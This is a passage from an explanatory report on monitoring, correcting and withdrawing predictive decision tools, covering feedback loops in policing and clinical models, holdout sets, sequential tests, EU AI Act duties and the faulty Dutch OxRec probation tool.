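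Van Amsterdam and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that a model that stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions. The theorem rules out an effect on the predicted outcome, but a tool can still be worth having for other reasons. If the centre had instead ended radiotherapy for the patients with slow tumours, survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%, the model would have remained calibrated, and half the patients would have avoided the side effects.

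The proof also relies on having only two groups, each with its own score. With more features, many kinds of patient can share one score, and a tool could help some and harm others without changing the average. The paper leaves such cases to future work.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In one example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default, so it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

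Conventional machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction the distribution depends on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying that model. Its *performative risk* is its average prediction error on D(θ), the data it helps to produce. Perdomo and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of model:

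- A *performatively stable* model θₛ has the lowest error of any model on D(θₛ). Retraining it on the data it produced gives the same model again.
- A *performatively optimal* model θₒ has the lowest performative risk, with each candidate θ judged on its own D(θ).

A stable model is compared with other models on one set of data, whereas an optimal model is also judged by how much easier it makes the data to predict. The paper illustrates this with a biased coin, an example we can adapt to lending.

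Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers, and 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would default if everyone got a neutral score of 50%. Each percentage point that a score is above or below 50% raises or lowers the actual default rate by a fifth of a point. If the bank predicts 70% for the first group, 74% default. It retrains the model to predict 74%, and 74.8% default. After a few more rounds the prediction settles at 75%, which matches the actual default rate, so the model is stable.

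The optimal model predicts that about 83% of the first group will default, but only 77% do. For the second group it predicts 17%, and 23% default. More extreme scores move both groups' default rates further from 50%, which makes individual defaults easier to predict. The optimal model's average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. The model with the lowest error is therefore badly calibrated and causes more of the riskier borrowers to default.

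Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error measure is mathematically well behaved and a small change in the model has only a limited effect on the data. Under similar conditions, stable models are close to optimal ones. With a cut-off, a small change in the model can have a large effect on the data, since moving a prediction from 19% to 21% may change how a whole group is treated. The hospital that kept starting and stopping follow-up care had no stable model.

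A stable model can still be harmful. If the radiotherapy centre retrains its model after the change, the new model predicts 70% survival for slow tumours and 30% for fast ones. The rule and the data stay the same, so the model is now stable. It is also calibrated on current patients and separates them better than when everyone received treatment. Its average squared error is 0.21, while even perfectly calibrated predictions would have an error of 0.23 if the centre treated everyone. Minimising prediction error would therefore favour the policy under which more patients die.

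Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, point out that the 2020 theory doesn't consider what happens when no model is in use, so it can't express the effect of deploying a tool, which is what a hospital or agency most needs to know. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) also separates accuracy from value, describing predictors that shape the data and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. This means roughly that no efficient test can tell the predictions from the outcomes.

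### The runaway patrol model

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. It usually scores places rather than people, but the best-known model of how directed attention can distort records comes from research on it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents the process as an urn of red and black balls.

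Each day, one officer patrols one of two areas, chosen by drawing a ball from an urn. A red ball means area A, and a black ball means area B. The ball then goes back into the urn. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too, which makes the officer more likely to return to that area.

Suppose a police visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would go to B about 52% of the time. Ensign and colleagues prove that in their urn model, where recorded crimes determine later patrols, B's share instead approaches 100%. Recorded crime depends on the number of visits as well as on the crime rate, so a small lead in recorded crime brings more visits, which increase the lead. If the two crime rates are equal, the patrols settle on a split that depends on chance and the starting records, and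 further visits do not correct it to an even split.

The researchers also ran the model with data from Oakland, California. The neighbourhood with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen one had 7, but estimated drug use in the second was 64% as high as in the first. Patrols allocated in proportion to drug use would have gone to the first neighbourhood 61% of the time, but the simulated patrols eventually went there every time. When the model gave equal weight to incidents reported by residents, which don't depend on where officers go, the distortion shrank but did not disappear.

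### Does the model describe real policing?

The 10% and 11% example describes a limit that could take an extremely long time to approach. By a rough calculation, if each area starts with 100 recorded crimes, a single officer making one visit a day would need billions of years to reach a 90–10 split. The distortion grows much faster when crime rates differ more or old records drop out, as in the Oakland simulation, which covered 1,000 days. A police force should therefore worry about the loop under such conditions, but the theorem alone doesn't show that a small difference in crime rates will soon produce a large distortion.

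The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, officers will find less of it where they go most often, which would weaken the feedback loop. However, the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* reports that a randomised trial of predictive policing in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime, so a police force can't count on deterrence to correct its records.

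Police also learn about many crimes from victims, which reduces the problem, as the mixed version of the urn shows. But Ensign and colleagues assumed that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on Bogotá in which models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where people were less likely to report crime.

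Semsar and colleagues ran a 300-day simulation using real crime records from Baltimore. Feedback loops appeared both with predictive software and with ordinary hot spot maps, which show where recorded crime is densest. The software was fairer on average, but they warn that its bias grew faster and could become worse over a longer period. In some cases the loop sent more patrols to White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city and its records. Like the urn model, the simulation does not account for patrols deterring crime.

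Evidence from real patrols is more reassuring but narrower. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. According to Semsar and colleagues, the trial found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two. But the analysts' choices may have had their own feedback loop, and the study didn't examine where patrols concentrated after long use. Brantingham and Mohler also co-wrote a favourable 2015 study of PredPol, a predictive policing product. R Street reports that several of that study's authors had a financial stake in the product.

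Ensign and colleagues suspect that tools for predicting reoffending have similar problems, because courts learn whether a defendant reoffends only if they release that person. This is the selective labels problem that bail trials face. Detention after a high score leads to fewer records, however, while a patrol or a hotline investigation leads to more.

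## Monitoring a tool whose warnings change the outcome

When staff act on a tool's warnings, its measured accuracy can become severely distorted. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients and simulated doctors who treated more of the patients it flagged, with growing success. The model's predictions stayed the same, but its measured AUC fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24, well below the 0.5 expected from chance.

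To monitor a tool whose warnings change the outcome, the deployer has to estimate what would have happened without the warnings. Few hospitals seem to have much practice at this. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reports that few papers on models used in hospitals described any ongoing monitoring.

### The log

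Every method depends on a record of each case, which the deployer has to start keeping before launch.

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The score and the data behind it | Nobody can recalculate a suspicious score |
| The model version and cut-off | A software update looks like a change in the patients |
| Whether and when the operator saw the score | A score that arrived too late looks like one that staff ignored |
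| The decision, and any treatment or service that followed | A prevented emergency looks like a false alarm |
| The reason for the decision | An override based on a new fact looks the same as one based on distrust |
| The outcome, its date and who recorded it | An outcome that nobody looked for counts as one that didn't happen |

Two hospitals run by Duke University introduced a simple early warning score that set off 175,357 alerts in a year. According to Amusa and colleagues, the score had no measurable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, so even a perfectly accurate score could have done little.

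### What each method can detect

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking inputs and alert rates | Live data and a baseline | A working tool produces a fairly steady pattern | Faults that were there from the start |
| Tracking outcome rates | Outcomes for everyone | Nothing else changed at the same time | Whether the model, the staff or the treatment caused a change |
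| Randomised holdout | Permission to withhold some scores | Staff handle those cases as they would without the tool | Small or sudden changes, if the holdout is small |
| Sequential test | A steady stream of cases with outcomes | Usually, that the records contain whatever influenced the treatment | How good the tool is now |
| Causal correction | An estimate of how well the treatment works | No hidden differences between treated and untreated people | Any influence of the tool other than through its alerts |

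Tracking inputs and alerts is easy and fast because nobody has to wait for outcomes. Amusa and colleagues describe a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the hospital then temporarily switched it off. A jump like that should be investigated, but it can't show whether the patients were sicker or the model had stopped working. The Dutch probation tool with swapped formulas might have passed this kind of check for years, because its error could have stayed the same from month to month.

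Tracking outcomes gets closer to what matters, but a before-and-after comparison can't by itself separate the tool's effect from other changes. At the University of California, San Diego, the death rate from sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower in the 145 days after the launch of a prediction model called COMPOSER than in the 705 days before. That is encouraging, but 145 days don't cover every season. A lack of improvement would have been just as ambiguous, because, as Ansari and colleagues point out, outcomes can fail to improve when clinicians don't trust an accurate model or when no effective treatment exists.

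### What a holdout measures, and what it costs

Suppose a tool flags 100 of every 1,000 patients on a hospital's wards, and 40 of those 100 would deteriorate under usual care. Treatment after the alert prevents deterioration in 20 of the 40. Another 20 patients deteriorate without being flagged.

If the hospital withholds the alert for a random share of patients, 40% of those the tool would have flagged deteriorate, compared with 20% of flagged patients whose alerts are shown. The 40% is the tool's real positive predictive value, and the difference of 20 percentage points is the benefit of showing the alert. The hospital gets both figures without a statistical model of how doctors choose treatments.

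The disadvantage is that some patients in the holdout deteriorate who would otherwise have been saved. The numbers below are for a hospital with 10,000 such patients a year.

| Share of patients held out | Alerts withheld in a year | Likely range of the measured value (true value 40%) | Additional patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 26–54% | 10 |
| 20% | 200 | 33–47% | 40 |

With the smaller holdout, a fall in the real value from 40% to 30% could easily go unnoticed for a year. Hospitals that use the same tool could pool their results if their patients and usual care are similar.

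Nurses who learn which patients the tool tends to flag can contaminate even a large holdout, just as they can a trial. A holdout also doesn't show what happened to families a hotline never investigated, so the hotline still needs outcome data from elsewhere, like the hospital records in the Colorado trial.

### Sequential tests

Testing the tool every month makes a false alarm more likely, just as testing many outcomes does. A *sequential test* avoids this by setting limits that control the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. The best-known type is *CUSUM* (cumulative sum).

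In a simple version, a hospital expects 40% of alerts to be correct. It adds 0.4 to a running total for each false alert and subtracts 0.6 for each correct one, but never lets the total fall below zero. If the share of correct alerts drops to 30%, the total rises by an average of 0.1 per alert until it crosses a set limit and triggers an alarm. Effective treatment can also trigger the alarm. If treatment saves half the patients who would have deteriorated, only 20% of alerts will look correct, and the total will rise by an average of 0.2 per alert until it crosses the limit.

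Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose testing only the patients who received standard care, because no additional treatment has changed their outcomes. These patients tend to have low scores, so the test compares outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk instead of measuring overall accuracy. It is valid under either of two assumptions:

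- Among patients with the same score and other recorded characteristics, the treated and untreated would have fared equally well under standard care.
- The two groups differ in some unrecorded way, but the resulting bias stays constant over time.

The second assumption is weaker and probably more realistic, since doctors often notice things that aren't in the record. It could still fail if a new blood test changed how doctors chose whom to treat.

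If doctors trust the tool enough to treat nearly everyone with a high score, few untreated high-risk patients remain, and the method can also take a long time to detect a decline. When researchers applied it to hospital records, it did raise an alarm during the pandemic for a model that predicts nausea after surgery and was not updated. A version that they kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

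A later paper, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), compares six CUSUM procedures for a model that predicts whether a discharged patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The clinician can book a follow-up appointment or leave the patient with standard care. Each procedure pairs one of three things to check with one of two sources of data.

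| What the test checks | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Easy to interpret | Can miss a decline in one group |
| Predictive values in chosen groups | Can detect a decline in one of them | Someone has to choose the right groups beforehand |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme for any group | Most sensitive in the simulations | An alarm may come from a tiny group, or from poor calibration since launch |

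The data can come from ordinary care or from a trial in which chance influences who gets a follow-up appointment. Such a trial is more intrusive than a holdout because it affects the treatment itself.

In the simulations, a test that ignored the effect of treatment detected a change fastest when the whole population's risk shifted, but was among the slowest in some other situations. Randomising treatment made little difference to the third kind of check. The paper therefore describes that check, run on ordinary records, as a reasonable choice for this model. The check still assumes that the records contain every important influence on both treatment and outcome.

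### Correcting the numbers

A sequential test can tell a hospital that something has changed, but not how accurate the tool is now. Ansari and colleagues offer a formula for that:

*true positive predictive value = observed value − (effect of the tool on the outcome rate ÷ alert rate)*

In the ward example, the tool flags 100 of 1,000 patients, so the alert rate is 0.1. Of those 100, 20 deteriorate despite treatment, so the observed value is 20%. Across all 1,000 patients, the tool reduces the number who deteriorate from 60 to 40, so its effect on the outcome rate is −0.02. The corrected value is 0.20 − (−0.02 ÷ 0.1) = 0.40, or 40%.

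Acting on alerts also lowers the tool's measured sensitivity. The tool flagged 40 of the 60 patients who would have deteriorated without it, so its real sensitivity is 67%. Because staff prevented 20 of the flagged patients from deteriorating, the hospital sees only 40 patients deteriorate, 20 of them after an alert, and sensitivity appears to be 50%.

The hospital has to estimate the −0.02, which it can't observe directly, from how much the treatment helps the patients who receive it and how many more patients receive it because of the tool. Suppose doctors treated 30 of every 1,000 patients before launch and now treat 80, and the treatment lowers the risk of those who receive it by 40 percentage points. The 50 additional treatments then prevent 20 cases per 1,000 patients (50 × 0.4), or 0.02 of all patients.

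This estimate assumes that the records contain everything that affects both who gets treated and who deteriorates, and the hospital can't check this from the records themselves. Doctors may treat a patient because she looks grey and confused, which the database doesn't show. The treated patients are then sicker than their records suggest, so the treatment seems less effective than it is. If the hospital estimates its benefit at 30 points instead of 40, the corrected value is 35%. If the treatment seems to have no effect, the correction is zero and the value stays at 20%.

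Ansari and colleagues argue that this error will be close to zero when the tool can't increase the number of treatments, for example because intensive care is always full. But that holds only if the hidden bias is the same before and after launch. A tool that changes which patients get the beds could easily change the bias too.

The evidence for the correction comes from simulations of a million patients and 100 clinicians. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones, even when the observed positive predictive value was off by about 65% in relative terms. In the paper's settings, however, the simulated clinicians had no private information to act on, so the simulations show that the formula works when its main assumption holds but don't test it when that assumption fails.

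The method also requires a yes-or-no outcome and a single prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it doesn't work for ward alerts that recalculate risk every hour. It assumes that the tool changes decisions only through its alerts. Allegheny's low-risk label breaks that assumption because it encourages screeners to dismiss a case. For now, the correction seems most useful as a check on a holdout, or as a rough guide where a holdout isn't possible.

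### Retraining without learning the wrong lesson

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) use the term "naïve updating" for retraining that ignores the score's effect on the records. They briefly suggest avoiding the problem by retraining only on people who never received a score.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues develop the idea of a holdout set in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022), and warn that people who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute for one. A doctor who leaves a high-scoring patient untreated usually has a reason, so a model trained on such patients would learn from an unusual group.

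The best size for the holdout balances two costs. People in it go without the score, but if it is too small, everyone else gets scores from a poorly trained model. With *N* people in total and *n* in the holdout, the total cost is

*k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)*

where *k₁* is the average cost per person without a score and *k₂(n)* is the average cost per person with a score from a model trained on *n* people. The second figure falls as *n* grows, quickly at first and then more slowly.

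The paper applies this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a region with about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, it estimates the best holdout size at 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or about 2.6%. A second method gives 13,313. Both estimates rely partly on synthetic data because the original data were not available.

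A rough calculation from the paper's figures suggests that the holdout would lead to 15 to 35 additional cases of pre-eclampsia, out of a total of about 8,170. The range is wide because the paper gives two rates for women without a score. If nobody had a score, the total would be at least 600 higher.

Under the paper's assumptions, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population, so a region with four times as many people needs a holdout only twice as large. A small hospital therefore has to hold out a larger share of its patients, which is another reason to pool data. A holdout that is somewhat too large is also safer than one that is too small, because results can worsen faster below the best size than above it.

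Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that in large populations, updating with a holdout works better than either naïve updating or never updating. The proof assumes that risks keep drifting over time and that more accurate scores lead to better outcomes. The second assumption fails for tools like the radiotherapy rule, where a holdout would keep the predictions accurate without making the policy less harmful. A deployer should therefore also compare outcomes for people inside and outside the holdout.

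### Is it ethical to withhold a score that works?

The main justification for a trial before launch is that nobody yet knows whether the score helps. That justification weakens once a trial has shown a benefit and staff rely on the tool. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding the output at that point may put patients at risk or unfairly reduce the care they get.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a holdout limits the harm from inaccurate scores to a small group, while without one the whole population eventually gets less accurate scores. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, describe this as a conflict between a doctor's duty to the individual patient and a regulator's duty to all patients. They think the regulator's duty supports using a random holdout.

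In the UK, a hospital doesn't need a patient's consent to use a prediction model, but Chislett and colleagues think it may ethically need consent to withhold one, because withholding isn't done for that patient's benefit. However, patients who agree will probably differ from those who refuse, so a model trained on those who agree may work less well for everyone else. Consent also can't justify exposing a volunteer to serious harm.

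The answer depends mainly on how much a person loses by going without the score. The loss may be small at a hotline where workers can look up the same records themselves, but a patient whose nurse has minutes to react could die. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that the deployer must make do with a less accurate model where going without a score is intolerable for even one person.

Several compromises reduce the harm. Chislett and colleagues discuss the first two below.

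| Compromise | What it offers | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hospitals or offices go without the score | Everyone in one place gets the same standard of care | Care depends on where people live, and the chosen sites may be unusual |
| Only volunteers go without it | People have a choice | Volunteers are rarely representative |
| The holdout runs only for a short period before each retraining | Fewer people miss out | A decline between these periods can go unnoticed |
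| Only scores near the cut-off are eligible | The clearest warnings always reach staff | Nobody measures how accurate the highest scores are |
| Chance decides between the old and new versions | Everyone has a score | Nobody learns how people fare without one |

For a hospital alert, the fourth option seems the best place to start. The benefit of a warning is most doubtful near the cut-off, and the hospital can use causal correction for the higher scores. A child welfare agency could more easily defend a small random holdout if screeners can still look up the family's history and the agency tells the public about the holdout.

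### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's only explicit rule on feedback loops, in *Article 15*, applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch. It requires their developers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The rule doesn't seem to cover models with a fixed formula, though they can also create loops, as in the example of the two neighbourhoods. Article 15(4) also requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people. That requirement might cover these loops, but it is much less specific.

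In the European Commission's text, Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions for use. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents immediately. But if the instructions require a hospital to track only the AUC, it could follow them and still draw the wrong conclusion. A buyer should therefore ask how the provider's monitoring method accounts for treatment.

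Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would be too short for a model that predicts what will happen within two years, so its deployer should set a longer period that data protection law allows.

Providers must also collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. They must follow a written plan, and the Commission must publish a template for it by 2 September 2027, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 72*. That is three months before the duties begin for tools listed in Annex III. Much of the data must come from deployers, but neither article requires police forces or other law enforcement deployers to share sensitive operational data. A police force may therefore be the only organisation able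 to check whether its own tool still works.

The July regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes it easier to check whether a feedback loop affects some groups more than others. Its new Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias, and it mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs. Deployers must meet strict safeguards, and the article doesn't require anyone to carry out such a check.

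### Who reads the results, and what should set off a response

In the system Feng and colleagues describe, alarms go to a quality assurance team that investigates the cause. Different people need to see different figures. The analyst who judges the tool's accuracy should not report to the manager who bought it. The deployer should agree on the triggers before launch, when nobody has a result to defend. The thresholds here are examples.

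| Figures | Who reads them, and how often | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Missing scores, inputs and number of alerts | Data team, weekly | More than 2% of cases lack a score, or alerts are 30% above or below the expected number for two weeks |
| Alerts seen, followed and overridden | Operators' managers and a staff representative, monthly | Staff act on fewer than one alert in five |
| Sequential test | Independent analyst, after each batch of outcomes | The total crosses its limit |
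| Holdout results | Independent analyst and the head of the organisation, every six months | The benefit is smaller than the minimum agreed before launch |
| All of these by race, sex and age | The same people, plus an outside member | A gap grows in two successive reports |

A trigger is of little use if nobody has to respond to it. As evidence of human oversight, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, looks for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, a route for escalating the problem and a record of what happened. It warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. When the trigger is met, the reviewer has to decide whether to correct, pause or withdraw the tool.

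An apparent improvement in the tool's performance should also trigger a check. If nurses in the ward example began to ignore the alerts, the observed positive predictive value would rise from 20% to 40%. The tool would appear twice as accurate in the monthly report, even though 20 more patients in every 1,000 were deteriorating.

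## Correcting, pausing and withdrawing a tool

A deployer that finds a fault can correct the tool while staff keep using it, pause it during repairs, or withdraw it for good. The three Dutch probation organisations paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, almost eight years after its launch and seven months after inspectors told them its calculations were wrong.

### What was wrong with OxRec

To use OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool), a probation officer answers 13 questions about a suspect or offender, on matters such as age, earlier violence, income and drug misuse. The software adds up a weight for each answer and uses a formula to convert the total into the chance of any new offence, and of a violent one, within one and two years. The prosecutor and the judge receive the result with the officer's advice. According to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026),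 officers used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

The inspectorate found three faults in the software, all dating from the launch in 2018:

- The formulas for detained and non-detained people were swapped, so the scores were too low for the first group and too high for the second.
- The software treated people detained for less than six months as not detained. Because of the swap, they got the right formula anyway.
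- The weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571 for general reoffending. In this type of model, that means drug misuse multiplied the rate of reoffending by about 1.67 instead of 1.77.

The second fault shows why a quick repair can be risky. Correcting only the swap would have applied the wrong formula to people with short detentions for the first time.

The design had problems too. Oxford researchers derived the weights from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009. When they tested the model on 15,401 Dutch cases before the launch, the AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and the model predicted far too much reoffending. They scaled everyone's risk down by the same factor instead of retraining the model. Eleven of the 13 questions were also defined differently in the two countries. In the Swedish data, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work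 a month, but Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children.

The Dutch version left out the original questions about migration background and severe mental illness. To avoid discrimination, it gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that share of the Swedish prisoners had one. It also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so people with psychosis got scores that were too low.

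### How many ratings were wrong

The inspectorate ran all of the roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through both the intended model and the Dutch software. For general reoffending, the software put 14.4% of the combinations in too low a category and 6.7% in too high a one. The total was 21%, which the inspectorate rounded to about a quarter in its press release. For violent reoffending, the total was 6%. If the 21% held for real cases, the software would put about 9,200 cases a year in the wrong category.

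It may not hold, because the simulation gave rare combinations of answers the same weight as common ones. For the same reason, we can't be sure that most real errors were underestimates. The swap raised the scores of people who had not been detained, and if they made up most of the caseload, overestimates could have been more common in practice.

The 21% also includes the effect of leaving out the two questions, although *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) attributes the whole figure to faults in the implementation. Some of the difference would remain even if the software had no faults, partly because the probation service has a good reason not to ask about migration background.

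### Why nobody noticed

The formulas were public, so anyone with a calculator could have found the swap by working through two or three test cases. But the probation service didn't test the software thoroughly enough, and it never repeated the validation. The original validation checked the model against research data, so it couldn't reveal a mistake in the software that staff use.

Officers had little chance of spotting the errors themselves. The scores had been wrong from the first day, so there was no sudden change to notice. The average error for general reoffending was about five or six percentage points, which is too small to look absurd. Officers saw the percentage but not the weights used to calculate it, and they often never learned whether someone had reoffended.

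Officers' training also discouraged them from doubting OxRec. An internal podcast said their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It suggested that an officer who rated someone "medium" when OxRec rated them "low" could check whether the score was within a point or two of the boundary, and adjust their judgement accordingly. The tool's average error was several times larger than that. Officers' final ratings matched OxRec's in 78% of cases, but nobody knows what they would have decided without it.

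No single person or body was responsible for the tool. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that its neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The probation service concluded that there was no discrimination and took no further action. His warning was about a different problem, but a proper investigation might have led someone to check the code.

### Seven months from warning to pause

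The inspectorate informed the organisations' boards in July 2025. The organisations corrected the swap that autumn but kept using OxRec until February 2026. State secretary Van Bruggen (2026) told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* that new working arrangements took time to prepare and that pausing earlier had not seemed responsible.

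That is understandable for a tool that officers used more than 800 times a week. But the replacement was fairly simple. Officers kept filling in their structured questionnaire, and a second reader or a peer review replaced the score. If the probation service had agreed on this arrangement in 2018, it could probably have stopped using the tool much sooner.

The inspectorate did not examine how the scores had affected officers' advice, or how much weight prosecutors and courts had given that advice. It found 97 published judgments that mention OxRec, but Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments. It also did not study what a pause would do to the probation service's work.

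The organisations plan to verify all the software before they use OxRec again. They are also investigating whether the questions about neighbourhood and income discriminate. Van Bruggen promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), Van Bruggen agreed that the update would cover the effects on public safety. Three other tools, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, remain in use. The inspectorate found no software faults in them, but two have no known Dutch validation.

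The public record of the pause is poor. The Salvation Army's probation service lists the tool as "In development" in its Algorithm Register entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, and leaves the start date blank. A defence lawyer could reasonably conclude that no client had ever received a score. An accurate entry would list the tool as in use from 2018 and paused since 12 February 2026.

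### Oregon and the Epic Sepsis Model

Oregon permanently withdrew the child welfare screening tool it had introduced in 2018, which was inspired by Allegheny's. In June 2022 the Associated Press reported that hotline workers would stop using the tool at the end of that month, and that the agency wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated. A spokesperson would not say what disparities had influenced the decision. Oregon switched to California's checklist, Structured Decision Making. The change may have been an improvement, but agencies with similar models could learn little from the explanation.

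Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, revised its tool instead. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63, although Epic had reported at least 0.76. Out of every 1,000 hospitalisations, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in about 181, but these included only 22 of the 66 sepsis cases, so it missed two thirds of them.

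In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had changed its sepsis model to use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. The new version also relied less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, which matters because an alert based on that order mostly repeats what the doctor already suspects. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. This should make the model fit local patients better, but each hospital then has its own version to validate, and a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence about the others.

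### The case against stopping too soon

People also make mistakes without a tool. The Dutch probation organisations cite research showing that professionals judge risk better with a scientific instrument than from experience alone. Even the faulty OxRec probably contained useful information, because everyone in the detained group was scored with the same wrong formula. The swap would have changed their percentages but not their order of risk.

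Suppose officers make 300 wrong ratings a month without a tool, 280 with a faulty one and 220 with a repaired one. Pausing the faulty tool for six months then causes 120 more errors than leaving it on. But each month sooner that the tool is repaired saves 60 errors, so the pause is worthwhile if it speeds up the repair by more than two months. It might, because switching the tool off puts pressure on managers. If officers make more errors with the faulty tool than without it, the deployer should switch it off immediately.

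This calculation leaves out the duty to be honest with the court. A probation service that knows a percentage is wrong shouldn't present it to a judge as correct, even if officers do slightly better with it on average. At a minimum, it should warn officers, prosecutors and judges on the day it confirms the fault.

A miscalculated formula is a stronger reason to stop using a tool than a fall in measured accuracy, which may mean that staff are preventing the predicted outcome.

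During a pause, the probation service can also gather evidence by running the repaired OxRec without showing officers the scores. It can then compare the scores with the officers' own judgements, and later with actual reoffending. This would fairly test the coin-toss claim.

### Stop conditions and who applies them

The deployer should write its stop conditions before launch, together with its monitoring triggers. The table gives some examples.

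| Finding | First response | Condition for restarting or continuing |
|---|---|---|
| The software gives a different result from the approved formula in any test case | Pause the affected scores the same day | Someone outside the development team reproduces a full set of test cases |
| Predictions are badly wrong for one group, such as people with psychosis | Withhold scores for that group | A new validation covers the group |
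| An input may discriminate unlawfully | Pause, or remove the input and retrain | A legal review and a comparison of accuracy with and without it |
| A holdout shows no benefit after two reviews | Withdraw | A new trial, as for a new tool |

A named person needs the power to stop the tool without getting the agreement of everyone who relies on it. The Dutch organisations coordinated their pause with the bodies that commission their advice. That makes sense for a long pause, but for the first two weeks the organisations could just inform these bodies. Restarting should require more people's approval than stopping, because by then there is time to consult them.

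Operators need a fallback they have practised. A hospital might have nurses return to fixed vital-sign limits, while a hotline could send uncertain cases to a second screener. The inspectorate notes that organisations can also lose their algorithms to a breakdown or a ransomware attack, so the fallback is worth preparing even if the tool never proves faulty.

The deployer should also notify the provider and the regulator. Oxford University could warn other agencies that build their own software from the published formula, even though it did not cause the swap. The AI Act's duties to suspend a risky system and report it would not have helped in 2025, because even the inspectorate, which considers OxRec a high-risk system, says it must comply only from August 2030. The probation service argued that OxRec was not an AI system because it does not keep learning. A deployer can avoid a dispute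 over whether the Act applies by putting the same duties in its own rules and its contract with the provider.

### Whether to reopen past cases

The hardest question is what to do for people whose scores were wrong. The Dutch government says it can't establish whether the faults changed any advice, let alone a sentence, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgement afterwards. Van Bruggen answered no when asked whether anyone had demonstrably received an unjustly harsh sentence because of an algorithm, but this gives little reassurance if the effect can't be established.

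One argument against reopening past cases is that the score was only one factor in the decision. A spokesperson for the Dutch Council for the Judiciary said in ANP's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering* that judges weigh all the facts, of which probation advice is only a part. Reviews also take staff away from current cases and can distress victims.

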